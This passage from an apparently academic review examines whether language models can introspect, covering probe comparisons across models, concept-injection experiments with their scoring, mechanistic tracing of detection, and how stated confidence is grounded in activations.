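An outside observer can also do well because it has similar knowledge to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then tried to predict the same model's successes from other models' activations on the same questions. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Because the probes use internal signals, the study tests whether a model has private information that its reports could draw on.

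On the full question sets, the models' own probes had no consistent advantage. Only Gemma's did better on factual questions, and Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two. This is probably because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that predicts when Gemma will succeed also predicts fairly well when Llama will.

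The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the range of self-advantages in AUROC for four models, including the larger Qwen3-32B. The counts are for pairs of the three smaller models.

| Dataset | Questions | Disagreements per pair | Self-advantage, all questions | Self-advantage, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10,000 | 1,588 to 2,320 | −.010 to .018 | .015 to .034 |
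| HotpotQA | 10,000 | 1,592 to 1,802 | −.012 to .021 | .015 to .025 |
| Mintaka | 4,000 | 805 to 973 | −.014 to .017 | .000 to .032 |

The advantage on the disagreements was significant in 9 of these 12 combinations of model and dataset, and in all nine combinations in the main experiment, which did not include the larger model. The advantage grew in the deeper layers, which fits the idea that it reflects whether a particular model recalls a fact. There was no advantage in mathematics, even on disagreements, perhaps because the difficulty of a calculation depends mostly on the problem, which every model is given.

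The advantage on factual questions is small, and the probes performed close to chance. The reported percentages imply that the models' own probes had an AUROC of roughly .5 to .6 on disagreements, compared with .7 to .8 on all questions.

Selecting questions where the two disagree also handicaps the observer, because the model is right on these questions exactly when the observer is wrong. If an outside probe has partly learned to recognize when the observer is right, it will be misled whenever it relies on that signal. Ashuach and colleagues did not retrain the probes on disagreements, which avoided the opposite problem of a probe learning to reverse the observer's signal. Their result is still good evidence that the activations contain model-specific information, but the gap on disagreements probably exaggerates how useful that information is.

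### Choosing questions on which they should differ

Including questions on which the model and the observer behave alike can make the self-advantage look smaller. Suppose they behave alike on 800 of 1,000 questions, where the model's report and the observer's prediction each match the internal signal 90% of the time. On the other 200, the report matches 60% of the time and the prediction 40%. The self-advantage is 20 points on those 200 questions but only 4 points overall.

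Researchers should therefore include many questions on which the model and the observer are likely to differ. They can find some without an answer key by looking for questions the two answer differently. But choosing questions because the observer mispredicted the internal signal would guarantee the model an advantage. It is safer to choose them by a separate measurement, such as disagreement among other models, or to select them with one batch of samples and score them with a new batch.

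The number of questions on which the two models disagree matters as much as the total. In Ashuach's study, one pair of models disagreed on only 142 of the roughly 1,000 school mathematics problems in GSM1K. If right and wrong answers are equally common, an AUROC near .5 has a standard error of about .05 with 142 questions and .012 with 2,320. An advantage of .02 would be too small to detect with 142 questions. Papers should report the self-advantage, both agreement scores and the number of questions, for the full set and for the questions on which the models disagree.

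For happiness ratings, the observer could be another model that reads the same conversation and predicts the first model's probe score. Martorell and Bianchi's third-person question about the assistant only partly substitutes for an outside observer, because the same model answered it. Conversations would be most useful when the two models' own probe scores move in different directions, since cheerful wording alone would then be a poor guide to both scores.

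## Changing the internal state to see whether the report follows

Researchers can change a model's activations and know what they changed, even though no outside observer can tell them what state the model is really in. If they add a pattern for "bread" on a random half of the trials and ask the model each time whether it notices anything, they can compare every answer with whether the pattern was added. This is only a partial check, because it covers the change and not the state the model was in before.

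Random changes also remove one source of shared error. The text is the same with and without the added pattern, so a familiar name or a cheerful phrase can't explain a difference in the model's reports. The added pattern could still affect the reports for the wrong reason, for example by making the model say yes to everything.

### Concept injection and its scoring

The standard procedure, *concept injection*, comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, who tested it on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. It has four steps:

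1. *Build a concept vector.* Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words.
2. *Explain the experiment.* The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network. It then asks whether the model detects one and what the thought is about.
3. *Inject the vector.* On some trials, software multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials it adds nothing.
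4. *Grade the reply.* A second language model checks that the reply is coherent, says yes, names the concept, and claims to detect something before it mentions the concept.

Three rates summarize the results. The *hit rate* is the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injection, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of control trials on which it reports one. The *correct naming rate* is the share of injection trials on which the model both reports an injection and names the right concept.

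A hit rate is meaningless without the false alarm rate, because a model that always says yes has a hit rate of 100%. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combines the two with a score from research on perception:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate to standard deviations on a normal curve, so a rate of 50% becomes 0. This table compares two invented models:

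| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that usually says yes | 90% | 80% | .44 | .55 |
| Model that usually says no | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | .675 |

The second model misses most injections, but its yes is much more informative.

### Accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

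- *Accuracy*: the description of the internal state is correct.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- *Internality*: the state affects the description inside the network, and not through text the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers internally that it is in the state before it reports it, instead of just turning the state into words.

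A model that learned in training to call itself a transformer describes itself accurately, but the description isn't grounded. If a steered model notices after several sentences that it keeps mentioning the sea, its report fails the test of internality because the model has read its own output. Gemini's estimate of its temperature would fail for the same reason, although it met Comșa and Shanahan's looser definition.

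The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers make a model more likely to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. It might write "I am thinking about" and then "love" only because that word is now the most probable. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought is a better test, since making "love" more likely does not obviously make "yes" more likely. Lindsey concedes that this gives only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

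### What Claude detected

Claude Opus 4.1 met the grader's conditions on about 20% of injection trials. This figure may be slightly too high, because Lindsey chose the strength and layer that worked best (the layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network). The model gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 4%.

Several controls support the result. Injecting the same vectors did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions it normally answers with no. In another version, the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming to detect it. It still detected the injection on 9 of 50 trials. Random vectors worked less well, leading to reports of an injection on only 9 of 100 trials even at a large size.

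In some failures, the injected concept affected the text but not the report. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The explanation in the prompt also helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had recognized the injected concept. An ordinary question about how a model feels may therefore elicit less than the main experiment did.

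### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. The rates varied with the layer at which they injected the concept:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Correct naming rate | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
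| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed the injected concept wrong, they mostly named common, concrete and pleasant words. If they could identify the concept, even their wrong guesses should tend to resemble it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

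Further experiments also separated detection from naming. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, its hit rate barely changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often after injections at later layers. Much of the correct naming therefore seems to occur because the ongoing injection pushes the model towards the word as it writes. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came as late as 43 words in.

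If a model could detect that something had changed, but not whether it was happier or more bored, it would have little basis for rating its happiness.

The detection result depends on the layer. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its hit rate was higher than either figure, so a bias towards answering yes explains only part of the result at that setting.

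In small models, a bias toward answering "yes" may fully explain why injecting a concept makes the model more likely to report an injected thought. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, injected concepts while asking other questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The injections made "yes" more likely on these questions too, by enough to account for the whole increase on the question about injected thoughts.

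### Can models tell an injection from an instruction?

Singh and colleagues had shown that simple predictors using only the input could match models on some introspection tasks. They then added a third kind of trial to Lindsey's experiment, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but the researchers did not change its activations. If models specifically detect changes to their activations, they should treat these trials differently from injections.

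When the only possible answers were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected injections with few false alarms, as Claude had. But they also classified the written instructions as injections. When the researchers added a third answer for changes to the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Gemma mostly chose "nothing". Qwen2.5-72B reported hardly any injections when it had two answers, and it couldn't tell the two kinds of change apart when it had three. Singh and colleagues argue that such models may be detecting that a trial is odd, without any special access to their own states.

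The experiment shows that these three models can't reliably say where a disturbance came from, but it is less clear why. The instruction to be obsessed with a concept is visible text, so a model could recognize it without any introspection. The models' failure to do so suggests that they also had trouble with the task or the answer options. Singh and colleagues found that the models were sensitive to the wording and to the order of the options. Singh and colleagues also had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

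Their second objection would apply even to a model that passed. Everything a language model does depends on its activations. When it labels a film review as positive, changing the activations that represent sentiment would change the label, but nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence of a separate process that monitors the one doing the task and can fail independently, for example by assigning low confidence to a correct answer.

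Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly is not an alternative to introspection, because a model that detects a change in its own activations is introspecting if its report meets Lindsey's criteria. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. A company that wants to use a model's stated confidence needs it to be accurate and grounded, and it may not matter whether a separate monitoring process produced it.

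### Tracing the signal through the network

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Lindsey, looked inside Gemma 3 27B for the parts that produce these reports. They injected 500 concepts and found a two-stage process. Soon after the injection, many internal features each respond weakly to the disturbance. Together they suppress later-layer *gate* features, which otherwise push the model to answer "no". When the researchers reset the strongest gates to the values they have without an injection, the hit rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found.

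The gates seem to develop late in training. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Assistant training can also suppress correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in the activations that is linked to refusing requests, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. A model can therefore answer "no" because of its training, even when it has information about the injection. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that on trials where their models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials.

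Zou and colleagues asked models to locate an injected concept instead of asking yes-or-no questions. They showed each model ten labeled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and scored only the first token of the answer. On average, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position on 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The researchers had kept the concepts that were easiest to locate, so accuracy for typical concepts would be lower. False alarms also varied with the labels. With one label format, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

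Two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, produced most of this behavior. The first group affected whether the models named any position, and the second affected which one they named. The researchers then ran the models using the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the second group's outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the second group's position on 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's on 3% to 5%. They rarely named a token's position when the token was replaced with the concept word and nothing was injected, so they weren't just reacting to odd words in the text.

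Finding the position of a disturbance may be an easy task, though. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected vectors into one of nine sentences at different stages in the training of OLMo 3 32B. They compared the model's answer with a linear probe trained to find the altered sentence:

| Stage of training | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
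|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe reached 37.2% even before training, when the model's weights were random. An injection leaves a trace that is easy to read, and the model learns to report it much later in training. A model that can report injections doesn't necessarily have access to anything less obvious. The finished model's accuracy also depended on the injection layer, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when the injection moved from the first layer to the seventh.

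Ferrara found that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters could not tell whether their computation had been altered. Their reports had an AUROC of .5007, where .5 is chance, although probes on two of the models detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. One model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. Zou's team used models of similar size but asked them for a position and selected the layer, strength and concepts that worked best, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results.

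One of the models Ferrara tested, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial. But it stated less confidence in that answer when its internal state had really been changed, and this confidence distinguished altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of .647. Scoring only the yes-or-no answers would have missed this effect.

In a later experiment that came closer to the question of feelings, Ferrara injected a "pain" state into a model. The state changed the model's behavior, and a probe could still detect it where the answer formed. When trained to name the state, the model did so without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, except in one comparison, where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

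### Where stated confidence comes from

Confidence is a better test case than an injected word, because models form some estimate of it in ordinary use. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, from Google DeepMind, tests two explanations of how Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might evaluate the answer automatically and retrieve that evaluation later.

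The prompt contained a question and the model's answer, followed by a new line, the instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon where the rating would begin. A language model can't look ahead in the text, so at the new line it doesn't yet know that it will have to give a rating. The researchers steered the activations towards high or low confidence at one token at a time:

| Token steered | Did stated confidence change? |
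|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | No |
| First token of the answer | No |
| Last token of the answer | Yes |
| New line after the answer | Yes, most in layers 21–25 |
| Token after the new line | No |
| Final colon | Yes, most in layers 30–35 |

The effect at the new line suggests that the model had already evaluated its answer. Swapping activations between questions supports this. Replacing the new line's activations for a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence answer lowered the model's confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it.

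The researchers then blocked attention, which stops one token from using information at another. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token. If the model had been working out its confidence at the colon, this block should have had a large effect. In a shorter prompt, blocking the colon from the new line changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the new line from the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the new line and then to the colon.

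This is probably not the only route. In the original prompt, blocking the colon from the new line had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the more than 100 tokens between them.

Stated confidence is thus better grounded than the mood ratings, which hardly changed when Martorell and Bianchi steered only the part of the conversation before the question. The table also helps explain why stated and token confidence agree so loosely. Steering the activations at the last token before the answer did not affect stated confidence, even though those activations determine the probabilities for the answer's first token.

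Grounding doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Gemma's stated confidence separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of only .71.

### From imposed states to ordinary ones

A steering experiment shows how a report changes, but not whether it was right before the change. In the equation S = T + C + e₁, raising the target state T by 0.1 raises the stated signal S by 0.1, however large the shared error C is. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show whether two signals agree because both are accurate or because they share an error. Researchers also can't be sure they changed T. A direction that separates confident from unconfident answers may partly represent how familiar the subject is, which could be part of C.

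One of Lindsey's experiments produced a report that was grounded but false. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This report depended on the model's internal state, as the grounding criterion requires, but the model had not chosen the word.

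Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, compared reports on natural and imposed states directly. They trained models to report quantities such as the activation of a single neuron, which researchers can measure exactly in ordinary use. They then tested each model on natural values and on values they had substituted:

| Natural values | Substituted values | Likely explanation |
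|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The model relies on something that usually goes along with the neuron's activation |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The model detects disturbances but can't read ordinary values |
| Accurate | Accurate | The report depends on the neuron itself |

Training on natural values alone mostly produced the first pattern, which Tang and colleagues call *causal bypass*. Including substituted values in the training largely fixed this, but the improvement did not carry over to neurons or layers left out of training. Natural and substituted values also affected the report through partly different attention heads. A mechanism that researchers find by injecting concepts may therefore be only part of what produces reports of ordinary states, or may hardly be involved in producing them.

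The imposed state may also be unlike any natural one. Lindsey acknowledges that concept injection is an unnatural setting for models, and the vectors in Rubin's main experiment were four times the size of a typical activation. A model might detect a change that large and still miss the smaller differences that arise in normal conversation. The DeepMind researchers checked for this problem and found that their interventions stayed within the natural variation between questions, which makes their result more relevant to ordinary use.

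It makes sense to start with changes to the internal state no larger than those that occur naturally, check that the report shifts gradually as the change grows, and then test the same report on unaltered activations. Researchers can take all three steps for token confidence, because they can measure its natural value, but only the first two for happiness, because they have no independent value to compare an ordinary rating with.
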